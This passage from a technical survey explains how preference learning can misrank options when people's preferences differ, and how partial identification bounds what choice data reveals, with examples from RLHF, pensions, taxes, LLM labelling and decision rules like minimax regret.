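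The Borda count ranks options in the same order as average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option. The grant example does not meet this condition, because opinions vary much more about the grant information than about the alternative.

The learned order can also depend on which responses the developers happened to include. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user.

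| Response | Value to type 1 | Value to type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 is the best on average. DPO favours it when response 3 makes up 2% of the responses in the dataset and the other two are equally common. If response 3 makes up 4%, DPO favours response 1, even with unlimited data. Response 2 beats response 1 in only 50.2% of their comparisons, but response 1 beats response 3 more often than response 2 does (57% compared with 52%), so extra comparisons with response 3 raise response 1 relative to response 2.

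To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center opinion surveys. For 306 of the questions, changing the mix of options in the comparisons could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner.

### Learning a spread of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each option a distribution of utilities instead of a single number. The simpler of their two versions learns a mean and a variance. An option that people value very differently wins about half its comparisons whether the alternative is good or bad, and the model can detect this pattern.

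They tested the idea on simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone. Options of 0.8 or more were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability. Option 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than option 0.75, but standard preference learning ranks it lower. The new model correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

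It also detected hidden context in real data. In one Anthropic dataset, some labels record which response was more helpful and others record which was less harmful. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two together. This drop made the mixture detectable even though the model had no information about which labels were which.

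Developers can use the distributions to avoid controversial responses. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the standard reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. A model that penalised wide distributions did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only two percentage points lower.

However, learning distributions can't replace the lost links between answers. Populations X and Y produce the same votes, and so the same learned distributions. The 50-50 votes don't even show whether those distributions are wide, because options with equal means split the vote evenly whatever their variances. The model also treats the utilities of two compared options as independent, so it can't represent that guests in X who love A dislike C. When it does find a wide distribution, people may be disagreeing with each other or wavering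 in their own answers.

### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility pooling can lose in the worst case. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. They assume unlimited data, utilities between 0 and 1, and Boltzmann noise with the same β for everyone.

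Suppose β = 5 and the host has a long menu. For 2.5% of the guests, one special dish is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. For the rest of the guests, the special dish is worth 0 and the others are worth 0.01. Because the majority barely cares, it votes against the special dish only 51.2% of the time, while the minority votes for it 99.3% of the time. These effects cancel out, so every vote is 50-50. The special dish has an average utility of 0.025 and each of the others about 0.01, but the host can't tell from the votes which dish is special. If the menu is long enough, the host will almost certainly miss it and get only about 40% of the best average utility.

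The general theorem is that, with one answer per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. The possible loss is therefore small when people answer erratically and large when they answer consistently, because consistent people give nearly the same answers whether their preferences are mild or strong. The possible loss does not keep growing with the number of options, unlike Zhao, Dai and Awasthi's bound for rankings from one person.

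Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It picks a mixture of responses that no other allowed mixture would beat in a vote. Standard preference learning can do much worse, as the approximate distortions for large β show.

| Method | Developer can change the model freely | Model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Standard preference learning | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

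The exponential case needs an unusual dataset, in which most comparisons involve a response that the original model almost never gives. All these figures are worst cases, and a real population may lose far less.

If people give two or more linked answers, the lower bound no longer applies to every method. It still applies to methods that rarely pick an option that loses every majority vote, including Nash learning and standard preference learning. To avoid the bound, developers therefore have to collect linked answers and use a method that takes advantage of the links.

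### Linking answers to people

In the grant example, the company could tell a uniformly annoyed population from a divided one by asking each user the same question twice. If all users are mildly annoyed, 42% of those who pick the grant information the first time will pick it again. If the population is divided, 62% will.

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much reward differences vary between people, then modify DPO to correct for that variation. In a small simulation, the correction moved the model towards the responses with the highest average utility. The correction is an approximation, and it can be inaccurate when a few people care far more than the rest.

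Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many answers per person are enough. Suppose someone prefers the first of two options with probability p, and let q = 1 − p. The difference in utility is then

(1/β) × [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …].

One answer from each of many people is enough to estimate the population average of p − q, but not the averages of the later terms. If each person answers the same question d times, the investigator can estimate the averages of the first d terms. When β = 1 and the true difference is 1, the first term is 0.46, the first five sum to 0.93, and the first ten sum to 0.99.

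Because the missing part shrinks so quickly, the number of repeats per person only needs to grow with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. They assume that β is known and the same for everyone, that utilities lie in a fixed range, and that each person's repeated answers are independent. The range matters because a student who values the grant information at 20 and one who values it at 10 would both probably pick it a thousand times in a row.

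Existing datasets rarely contain enough repeated comparisons from the same person. In January 2024, the chatbot comparison site now called LM Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and a user's votes could be about different tasks.

Developers could instead have every type of user label every comparison. Suppose the second of two responses has utility 3 higher for one type and 1 lower for the other. With β = 1, both types pick the second response 25.6% of the time and both pick the first 3.5% of the time. The ratio of these rates is about 7.4, or e². The exponent is the sum of the two utility differences, 3 and −1, so halving it gives the average difference, 1. Shirali and colleagues use this calculation to build a training loss. Given enough data, minimizing that loss finds the policy with the highest average utility.

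Their loss uses only the comparisons on which all types of user agree, so it discards 71% of the data in this example. They prove that this waste is unavoidable for any loss that, like DPO's, trains the policy directly and depends on the responses only through the probabilities that the new and original models give them. With more than three types of user, such a loss can reliably find the best policy only if it ignores every comparison on which the types disagree.

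The theorem concerns this way of training, not the information in the data. A developer can use all the answers by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, though this takes more computation and memory.

In a test with three simulated types of user, the reward model trained on agreed labels matched the true average ranking in 93.9% of cases, compared with 89.6% for standard training. The test's design favoured the new method because the researchers kept drawing new labels for each pair of responses until all three types agreed.

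### What anonymous data can still provide

Anonymous answers can be enough to rank options by average utility, given an extra assumption about how people differ. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume that people's differences from the average are symmetric, so for every person who likes some options more than average and others less, there is another with the opposite differences. They prove that, under this assumption and with Boltzmann noise, the majority in any vote between two options prefers the one with the higher average utility.

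Their sign estimator therefore learns only which option wins each vote, not the size of the majority. In Shirali and colleagues' example, the two equally common types are mirror images. Majority votes rank response 2 first, response 1 second and response 3 last, which is the correct order by average utility. This order stays correct however often response 3 appears in the dataset.

The assumption fails in the grant example, where a large group is slightly annoyed and a small group benefits greatly. The sign estimator would follow the 58% majority and leave the information out. Anonymous data can sometimes show that the assumption is false, because under it majorities never form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But the absence of cycles doesn't show that the assumption is true.

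For rewards that are linear in known features, the sign estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. Finding the exact best fit is NP-hard in general, and Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation instead.

They tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, made by giving a language model summaries of real people's survey answers. They did not impose symmetry. Compared with standard training, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°, and the share of comparisons on which the two disagreed from 12% to 8%. It also beat a method that used the record of who answered to sort people into two, three or five groups. These results are encouraging, but the simulated people may differ from one another in simpler ways than real people do.

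Developers could also try reweighting the data so that neglected people count for more. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show why this requires knowing who gave each answer. If developers can weight each person's answers separately for each question, training can produce any weighted average of people's preferences. If everyone has to count equally, at most one set of preferences reproduces all the vote shares, and changing how often each question appears doesn't change that set. When no set reproduces them, as with DPO in Shirali and colleagues' example, changing the mix of questions does change the result, but it doesn't reliably favour the neglected people.

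In the grant example, the reward model would learn the true average of 3.2 only if the company gave low-income users 95% of the weight. To calculate that percentage, the company would already need to know how much each group cared. Developers can therefore use reweighting only to apply an average they already know.

Anonymous votes still limit the share of people who can favour each option. If 60% of guests prefer B to A, no more than 40% can have A as their favourite. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate this upper limit for every option and choose each option with a probability proportional to its limit. In populations X and Y, each dish has a limit of 50%, so the host would pick each with probability one third. In a test with rankings of 20 films, the limits averaged 19%. The true shares must average 5%, so the limits were informative but loose.

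### Choosing how to combine preferences

With better data, a host can learn what each guest wants, but how to weigh the guests against one another is a question of fairness that the data can't settle. Suppose a host knows that dish A is worth 10 to six guests and 0 to the other four, and that dish B is worth 5 to all ten. A has the higher average, 6 against 5, and wins the vote. B is better for the worst-off guests, who would get 5 instead of 0. A host who wants every guest's favourite to have a fair chance might draw a guest's name and order that person's favourite, which would be A 60% of the time.

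Shirali and colleagues give a partial argument for averaging. Choices determine each person's rewards only up to a constant, so adding 100 to all of one guest's rewards would fit that guest's choices equally well. Doing so could change who seems worst off, but not which dish has the highest average. They prove that, under mild conditions, weighted averages are the only rules that give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices.

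Choices don't provide the information a host needs to protect the worst-off guest. Protecting that guest may still be right, and the host could get the information elsewhere, for example by asking about allergies.

Averaging also requires a judgement about how to compare people. Doubling one guest's rewards and halving their β doubles their influence on the average without changing their choices. The usual assumption that everyone has the same β determines how much each guest counts, but it cannot be confirmed from any record of choices. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

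The rule can also affect how people answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under standard training on pooled answers with Boltzmann noise, a person gains by overstating how much they care. Following the wishes of a randomly chosen guest removes this incentive. But in population X it would mean ordering A or C and never B, the only dish that nobody ranks last.

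## Calculating bounds on what people prefer

Anonymous votes between dishes don't show how many guests have each one as their favourite, but they do set an upper limit on the number. This is partial identification, in which the data and assumptions leave several possibilities open and exclude others. An investigator can work out what remains in three steps:

1. State the data and the assumptions, including the behavioural model.
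2. Find every preference, or every mix of preferences in a population, that fits both. These make up the identified set.
3. Calculate the quantity of interest for each member of the set and report the range.

Suppose a large company asks 1,000 randomly chosen employees which of two dishes, A or B, they want at a party. 800 reply, and 560 of those prefer B. If the investigator assumes only that the replies are truthful, the 200 who didn't reply might all prefer A or all prefer B, so the share of the 1,000 who prefer B is between 56% and 76%. Assuming that the employees who didn't reply resemble the others would give a single figure of 70%, but the replies contain no evidence for that assumption.

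### Sharp bounds and confidence intervals

Bounds are sharp if the data and assumptions justify no narrower ones. Bounds of 50% and 80% on the share of employees who prefer B are correct but not sharp, because the share is above 50% whatever the silent 200 prefer.

Even sharp bounds can enclose values that don't fit the data. In the browsing example, the session logs fit either a user who wanted an average of 10 items per session or one who wanted 2. The sharp bounds are 2 and 10, but nothing in the identified set gives a value of 5. Reporting the two values is better here than reporting the range between them.

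An identified set is the range of answers that unlimited data would leave open. A confidence interval also allows for sampling error. With 1,000 employees, a 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer B runs from about 53% to 79%. Asking a million employees, with the same response rate, would narrow this to almost exactly 56% to 76%, and asking more would not narrow it further. Within that range, 57% fits the replies as well as 66% does, so the replies give no reason to favor the middle.

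The economist Ragnar Frisch used the main idea as early as 1934. Charles Manski developed it into a general method, starting in 1989 with missing data of this kind.

### Choices that follow the default

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) applies the method to people whose choices depend on how the options are presented. Suppose a phone company randomly assigns its customers to two groups. Customers in the first group get plan A unless they ask for plan B, and 60% end up with A. Customers in the second group get B unless they ask for A, and 30% end up with A.

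The investigator makes three assumptions besides random assignment. The default doesn't change which plan a customer prefers. Customers who would choose the same plan under either default prefer that plan. And no customer chooses a plan because the other one is the default.

Under these assumptions, a customer who takes A when B is the default would also take A when A is the default. The 30% in the second group who took A therefore represent people who always choose A. Similarly, the 40% in the first group who took B represent people who always choose B.

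| Choice when A is the default | Choice when B is the default | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 30% |
| B | B | 40% |
| A | B | 30% |

The company gets these shares without observing anyone under both defaults. The customers in the last row choose whichever option is the default, so their choices don't show what they prefer. The share of all customers who prefer A is therefore between 30%, if everyone in that row prefers B, and 60%, if everyone in it prefers A. Observing a million more customers wouldn't change this range.

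If we also assume that the switchers' preferences are divided in the same way as everyone else's, we can estimate a single share who prefer A, 30/70 or about 43%. This assumption fails if people who care more are more likely to resist the default. For example, if most people who prefer B care strongly and most who prefer A care little, many of the switchers will prefer A, and the true share will be above 43%. If the switchers have no settled preference, like the undecided tenant, the 43% applies only to the customers who do have one.

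Without the assumption that a default only pulls people toward it, we must allow for customers who reject whatever the company has selected. All of the 30% who chose A against the default could be such people, in which case 60% of customers follow the default, 10% always choose B and nobody always chooses A. The range then widens to between 0% and 90%. Goldin and Reck point out that without this assumption, most people may prefer one option even though most choose the other under both defaults.

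A different experiment could narrow the range. Suppose the company gives some customers more time to decide, and finds that 40% of them take A when it is the default and 35% when it isn't. Now 35% always choose A, 60% always choose B and only 5% switch. If extra time doesn't change what people prefer, the share who prefer A is between 35% and 40%, so the 43% was wrong. Goldin and Reck call a change like the extra time a decision quality instrument, because it affects how well people choose but not what they want.

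### Enrolment in a pension plan

Goldin and Reck tested their method on 9,887 employees of a large US health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up for the firm's pension plan, and 49.1% did. After that, the firm enrolled new employees automatically, and 85.9% stayed in.

By the same reasoning as for the phone plans, 63.2% of employees would make the same choice under either policy, and 77.7% of this consistent group prefer to enrol. Conclusions about all employees depend on the assumptions. In this table, each row after the second adds one assumption to the second row.

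| Assumption | Employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| Some employees may go against any default | 35.0% to 100% |
| Defaults only pull people towards themselves | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Consistent employees are at least as likely as switchers to prefer enrolling | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Switchers have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% |
| The same, but only among employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
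| Within such groups, employees accept the default when little is at stake for them | 69.2% |

In the firm's records, groups with more consistent employees also had a larger share who preferred to enrol, so 77.7% is probably too high for the whole firm. The last two rows allow for differences between groups, but still depend on assumptions about employees within each group.

Sampling error matters much less than the choice of assumption. In the second row, the standard errors are 0.8 percentage points for the lower end of the range and 0.5 for the upper end. Allowing two standard errors at each end widens the range only from 49.1–85.9% to about 47.5–86.9%.

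The table depends on the assumption that consistent employees choose what they prefer. Someone who neglects the future might refuse the pension under either policy and regret it later. Goldin and Reck found some evidence that supports the assumption. Employees had to stay two years to keep the firm's contributions, and groups whose members tended to leave sooner were also less likely to prefer enrolling, so many of those who refused may have had a good reason. But if a large group makes the same mistake under both policies, the true share could lie outside the bounds.

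### Working hours under a new tax

Manski (2014), in *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, asks what a government can predict about a new income tax from the hours people work under the current one. Economic theory doesn't settle whether a higher tax makes people work more or less. They might work less because each hour earns less, or more because they need more hours to earn the same income. Most empirical studies conclude that people work less. Manski suspects this conclusion may come from the studies' models, which generally assume that hours respond to pay in one direction and that everyone in a broad group responds alike.

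Manski starts by assuming only that people want more income and more leisure. In one example, the current tax takes 15% of the first $50,000 a year and 25% of anything above that. The proposed tax takes 20% of all income. A worker can work either full time or half time, and would earn $150,000 before tax for full-time work.

| | Take-home pay now | Take-home pay under the new tax |
|---|---|---|
| Full time | $117,500 | $120,000 |
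| Half time | $61,250 | $60,000 |

If this person works full time now, they will continue to do so. They already prefer full-time work at the current rates, and the new tax makes full-time work pay more and half-time work pay less.

If the person works half time now, we can't tell from that choice what they would do under the new tax. We know only that they value the extra free time at more than the $56,250 that full-time work would currently add. The new tax raises that amount to $60,000, so they would switch to full-time work only if they value the time at less than that.

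The same reasoning works when people can choose any number of hours. The two taxes take the same amount from an income of $100,000, which this worker earns in two thirds of full-time hours. Someone who works at least that much now will still work at least that much under the new tax, although they may work more or less than before. The reasoning gives no prediction for someone who works less than that now. For a person who would earn $500,000 full time, the threshold is one fifth of full-time hours.

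People who would earn less than $100,000 working full time pay more under the new tax, however much they work. They will be worse off, but their current hours don't predict how much they will work under it. So an investigator can sometimes tell whether a change will hurt someone without knowing how they will respond.

To see how much further assumptions help, Manski simulated a population with known preferences and tried to predict the revenue from a 25% flat tax. The current tax in the simulation took 20% of the first $100,000 and 30% above that.

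| Assumptions | Revenue per person under the new tax |
|---|---|
| People want more income and more leisure | $593 to $18,969 |
| Also, preferences have the same distribution at every wage up to $200,000, and likewise at every wage above it | $3,744 to $14,149 |
| Also, everyone's utility function has a standard form, known as CES | $6,883 to $10,444 |
| Also, everyone within each of the two wage groups is equally willing to trade leisure for income as their relative value changes | No preferences fit |

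The true figure was $9,211, which lies in all three ranges. The last assumption was false in the simulation, and this was detectable because no mix of preferences in the higher wage group fitted the data. An empty identified set shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but assumptions can also be wrong when the set is not empty.

Even the narrowest range includes the $7,652 per person that the current tax raised, so the government still couldn't tell whether the new tax would raise more or less.

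### Predictions that don't require the true payoffs

Infinitely many reward functions fit the tenants' moves between the flat and the house by the sea, because potential shaping changes the reward function without changing the moves. Some predictions about the tenants are still the same under all of these reward functions. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which predictions these are, assuming that the discount factor and the form of the noise are known.

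Adding a fixed amount to a payoff always has a single predicted effect on behaviour. For example, with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 as before, the council's yearly grant for staying in a house has the same effect on tenants' moves under the original rewards and the shaped ones. Removing an available action usually has a single predicted effect too.

Changing a payoff by a percentage generally affects predicted behavior differently under the original and shaped rewards. Suppose the council instead pays half the cost of moving out of the house. Under the original rewards, moving out costs nothing, so the offer is worth nothing and people still leave 13% of the time. Under the shaped rewards, moving out costs 10 and moving in is worth 9. With half the cost paid, the best plan is to move in and out every other year, and people in the house leave 84% of the time.

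Kalouptsidi and colleagues describe the same problem in studies of firms that enter and leave a market. To model these firms' decisions, researchers usually set one of three unknowns to zero: the fixed cost of operating, the cost of entry, or what a firm gets for its assets when it leaves. If they wrongly set the fixed cost to zero, the estimated entry costs and asset values come out too high. The model still fits the data perfectly, but it greatly overstates the value of a subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs, and it predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to collect the subsidy.

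They also compared two models of how US landowners decide whether to plant crops. One assumed that certain costs of switching land use were zero, and the other estimated those costs from land prices. Both models predicted the same long-run response of land use to higher crop returns. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, which a fertiliser tax might cause.

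When a prediction is not determined, an investigator can still bound it. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) bound quantities such as average welfare, and add mild restrictions one at a time to see how much the range shrinks.

The council's offer shows how this works. Assume that a year in the flat is worth 0, a year in the house is worth at least as much, and nobody enjoys moving out. Let moving out be worth −c. Any c from 0 to 10 then fits the observed moves, as long as moving in is worth 0.9c and each year of staying in the house is worth 1 − 0.1c. The offer is worth more when c is larger, so people in the house will leave between 13% and 84% of the time, depending on c. If the council also knows that c is at most 2, the range shrinks to 13% to 29%.

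These figures take the discount factor as given. Kalouptsidi and colleagues can relax this assumption by letting the discount factor vary within an interval chosen in advance. Payoff restrictions like those Hao and colleagues applied to Iowa farmers could supply such an interval.

### Labels from language models

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of people to label text, for example as toxic or harmless. To guard against mistakes, they may ask one model several times or ask several models. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies what these labels reveal about prevalence, the true share of texts that are toxic.

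Without further assumptions, the labels put no bounds on the share of texts that are toxic. Suppose a panel flags 40% of texts. It may flag 40% of the toxic texts and 40% of the harmless ones, so the flags would be unrelated to toxicity and the toxic share could be anything from 0 to 1. The same argument applies to every pattern of answers from any number of models. It would fail if the models' errors were known to be independent, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

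Assuming that toxic texts get at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't help, because "at least as many" includes equally many. Confidence intervals don't help either. Chen and colleagues prove that, without stronger restrictions, any method whose 95% confidence intervals are valid must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

Comparing the models with validated labels does narrow the range. Suppose this comparison shows that a model flags at least a fraction a of toxic texts and passes at least a fraction b of harmless ones. If it flags a fraction w of all texts, the prevalence θ satisfies

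(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a.

The upper bound holds because the model flags at least a fraction a of the toxic texts, so w is at least aθ. The lower bound holds because the model flags at most a fraction 1 − b of the harmless texts, and its other flags are on toxic ones.

Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 texts, 65% of which experts had labeled toxic. GPT-4, one of three older models in the test, flagged 56.2% of the texts. It flagged 79.5% of the toxic texts and correctly left 87.1% of the harmless ones unflagged. The formula puts the share of toxic texts between 49.7% and 70.7%.

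The result is a range because the formula treats the two accuracy rates as minimums. If the rates were exact, the result would be (0.562 + 0.871 − 1)/(0.795 + 0.871 − 1) = 65%. That would be a strong assumption for a new collection of texts, in which the toxic ones might be harder to spot.

How much the labels can narrow the range also depends on how the researchers repeat the measurement and what they record.

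- **One model, several wordings of the question.** If the wordings are interchangeable, it is enough to record how many times the model answered "toxic". A mistake the model makes under every wording stays hidden however often the researchers ask.
- **Several models, one question each.** The researchers should record which model gave which answer, because some models are more accurate than others.
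- **Several models, several wordings each.** The researchers should record which models agreed on each wording. Five flags from one unreliable model are weaker evidence than one flag from each of five reliable models.

The cost of recording too little was large in the toxicity data.

| Data | What the researchers kept | Range for prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 texts | Each model's answers | 49.7% to 70.7% |
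| 1,000 texts | Only the number of flags per text | 34.8% to 73.1% |
| 28,194 other texts | Only the number of flags per text | 55.4% to 100% |

Counting flags treats GPT-4 and Claude-2 the same, even though Claude-2 caught only 34.5% of the toxic texts. The largest dataset has the widest range because adding thousands of texts doesn't restore the missing names. More cautious accuracy estimates, which allow for the limited number of validated texts, widen the range in the first row to 46.8–74.4%.

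A simulation of the first design shows the difference between valid bounds and sharp ones. One model answers five wordings of a question about each text, and on average at least 70% of its answers are right, both for toxic texts and for harmless ones. Using only the average share of "toxic" answers, the formula puts the prevalence between 38.3% and 81.2%. But the prevalence can't be 81.2%, because even if the toxic texts were the 81.2% with the most "toxic" answers, only 68% of the answers about them would be "toxic", less than the required 70%. Using the number of "toxic" answers for each text gives the sharp bounds, 47.9% and 78.4%.

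A developer who wants to replace human raters with models still needs some human labels. Suppose the models predict whether users would prefer a new version of a chatbot. Without users' own answers to compare with, the share who prefer it could be anything, even if 20 models agree on every prediction. A few hundred validated answers could make thousands of predictions useful, provided that the models are about as accurate on the remaining cases as on the validated ones.

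Better models help once someone has measured their accuracy. Suppose a model correctly classifies at least 95% of the users who prefer the new version and at least 95% of those who don't. If it predicts that 60% of users prefer the new version, the true share is between 58% and 63%. But experts provided the validated labels in the toxicity test, and users' answers about their own preferences are a less certain standard because users can misjudge what they want.

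### Computing the ends of the range

More computation can't narrow an identified set, but an investigator may need a lot of it to find the set's bounds. Calculating the bounds for the phone plans took only subtraction, but calculating Manski's bounds on tax revenue required searching through every possible ranking of combinations of income and leisure.

A small version with two wages and two choices of working hours has eight combinations of income and leisure across the two taxes. There are 40,320 ways to rank them, but only 53 of the rankings always put more income and leisure above less. The unknowns are the shares of the population with each of the 53 rankings. The shares can't be negative, must add up to 1, and must reproduce the choices people made under the current tax. Revenue under the new tax is a weighted sum of the shares, so finding its lowest and highest values is a linear programming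 problem, which standard software solves efficiently.

The full simulation had 24 combinations in each wage group, which can be ranked in about 6 × 10²³ ways. Excluding rankings that contradict "more is better" left 7,654 in one group and 4,000 in the other, few enough for the same software to handle. Excluding the others was the hardest part of the computation.

If the form of the noise is unknown, the bounds must allow for infinitely many possibilities. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2019) starts from the form that a researcher has assumed, such as the Boltzmann model, and allows every form within a chosen distance of it. For a broad class of economic models, the paper shows that finding the lowest and highest predictions for given payoffs reduces to a convex problem with only a few unknowns. Such problems are comparatively easy because a search can't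 get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The researcher must still run an outer search over the payoffs. As the permitted distance grows, the range of predictions approaches the sharp bounds for noise of any form.

A search that stops too early gives too narrow a range. An investigator who tried only moving costs of 0 and 2 in the housing example would report that people leave between 13% and 29% of the time, and would miss the 84%. When an exact search is too slow, dropping some of the constraints is safer than stopping early. The range may then be wider than necessary, but it will contain every answer that fits.

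### The objection that bounds are too wide

A range such as $593 to $18,969 is of little use for planning a budget, but a single figure would require stronger assumptions. Manski argues that researchers who study working hours usually choose these assumptions for convenience and offer no evidence for them. If the assumptions are wrong, the single figure may be wrong too, and the government could not tell from the figure itself.

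Whether a range is too wide also depends on the decision. If the phone company will keep offering plan A as long as a quarter of its customers prefer it, a range of 30% to 60% is narrow enough. If it wants to make the more popular plan the default, the range is too wide, and the company needs either more evidence or a rule for choosing under ambiguity. The pension figures are a borderline case for a firm that wants to enrol people automatically if most of them prefer it, because the lower bound, 49.1%, is just short of a majority.

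Reporting ranges under several sets of assumptions shows which assumptions people who disagree would have to argue about. In the pension study, all three point estimates are above 69%, so a critic who doubts that most employees want the pension has to reject all three assumptions about the switchers. In the tax simulation, the assumption about the form of people's utility functions narrows the range by about two thirds, so that is the assumption to check first.

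Manski sees better data as the only way to improve predictions about taxes. Governments could randomly assign people to different tax schedules, though this would be hard to arrange. It would be easier to record each person's choices at several wages, or to ask people what they would do in situations they haven't faced. A survey could ask the half-time worker whether they would work full time if it paid $120,000 after tax and half-time work paid $60,000. The answer would settle the prediction for that worker, if people can accurately predict their own choices.

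## Choosing an action when several preferences fit the data

Suppose an assistant has to book a week's holiday for someone whose past bookings fit two reward functions equally well, one in which the person loves mountains and one in which they love museums. The assistant has calculated the value of four trips under each reward function, but can't tell which function is correct.

| Trip | Value if the person loves mountains | Value if the person loves museums |
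|---|---|---|
| A: mountain trek | 12 | 0 |
| B: museum tour | 0 | 8 |
| C: old town in the hills | 6 | 5 |
| D: beach resort | 5.5 | 5.5 |

### Looking for a trip that is best either way

The ambiguity would be harmless if one trip were best under both reward functions, such as a trip worth 13 to a mountain lover and 9 to a museum lover. The assistant can also discard any trip that is worse than another trip under both reward functions. For example, it could discard a trip worth 5 under both, because the beach resort is worth more under both. It can't discard any of the four trips in the table this way, because in any pair, each trip is better under one of the reward functions.

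Governments face the same difficulty when choosing tax policy. In *Identification of Preferences and Evaluation of Income Tax Policy* (2012), an earlier version of the tax study, Manski says that a government should adopt a new policy if it does at least as well as the current one under every feasible distribution of preferences, and better under at least one. If the new policy does better under some feasible distributions and worse under others, the government can't rank the two. Manski writes that decision theory offers several reasonable criteria for such cases, but that none is logically optimal.

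A government will likely be unable to rank some policies, because judging welfare takes more knowledge than predicting behaviour. Manski's simulation allowed 21,311 combinations of preference parameters. In each of the two wage groups, these fell into only about 100 classes, each with its own pattern of working hours under the two taxes. A government could predict everyone's hours exactly and still not know how much a tax would help or hurt them.

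### Three rules and three different trips

When no trip is best in both cases, the assistant needs a rule. It could weight each reward function and book the trip with the highest average value. It could book the trip with the best worst-case value. Or it could book the trip whose largest possible regret is smallest, a rule called minimax regret.

The best trip is worth 12 to a mountain lover and 8 to a museum lover. Trip C is worth 6 to the mountain lover and 5 to the museum lover, so its regret is 12 − 6 = 6 for the first and 8 − 5 = 3 for the second. Its average value with equal weights is (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5.

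| Trip | Average value | Worst-case value | Regret if mountains | Regret if museums | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **6** | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| C | 5.5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | **6** |
| D | 5.5 | **5.5** | 6.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

Equal weights favour the trek, the best worst case favours the beach, and minimax regret favours the old town.

The rules often agree, though. In one of the parcel examples, the customer's feedback showed that the values of delivery to the door and delivery to the neighbour averaged 5, and that a third option was worth 7. If all values lie between 0 and 10, the third option has the best worst case (7 instead of 0) and the lowest maximum regret (3 instead of 10). It also has the highest average value if the learner has no reason to favour the door or the neighbour. Any of the three rules would have kept the learner from choosing the door.

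### What each rule assumes

Using equal weights assumes that the person is as likely to love mountains as museums, which the past bookings don't support. But the assistant doesn't need an exact probability. Trip A has the highest average if the probability of mountains is above 46%, D if it is between 31% and 46%, and B if it is below 31%. Someone confident that the probability is at least 60% can therefore book the trek.

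Comparing actions by worst-case value requires no probabilities, but the two reward functions must share a zero point. Choices usually don't reveal whether a constant has been added to a reward function, so the data might fit equally well if every value in the mountain column were 10 higher. The museum tour would then have the best worst case, 8, even though it has the largest regret. The other two rules would give the same answers as before. To use worst-case value, the assistant has to know of some outcome, perhaps staying at home, that is equally good under both reward functions.

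Minimax regret avoids this problem because constants cancel when we subtract one value from another. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer it to worst-case value because it counts a low value against a policy only if some other policy would have done better. All three rules still need a common unit. If every value in the museum column were twice as large, equal weights would favour D and worst-case value would favour C.

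Minimax regret can also depend on options the assistant would not choose. Suppose the museum tour sells out. The best remaining trip for a museum lover is now the beach, worth 5.5, so the largest regrets become 5.5 for the trek (A), 6 for the old town (C) and 6.5 for the beach (D). The assistant switches from the old town to the trek, even though it was not going to book the tour. A defender could reply that regret compares a choice with the available options, and the tour is no longer one of them. But the old town is also a weak choice because no probabilities over the possible preferences would give it the highest average value.

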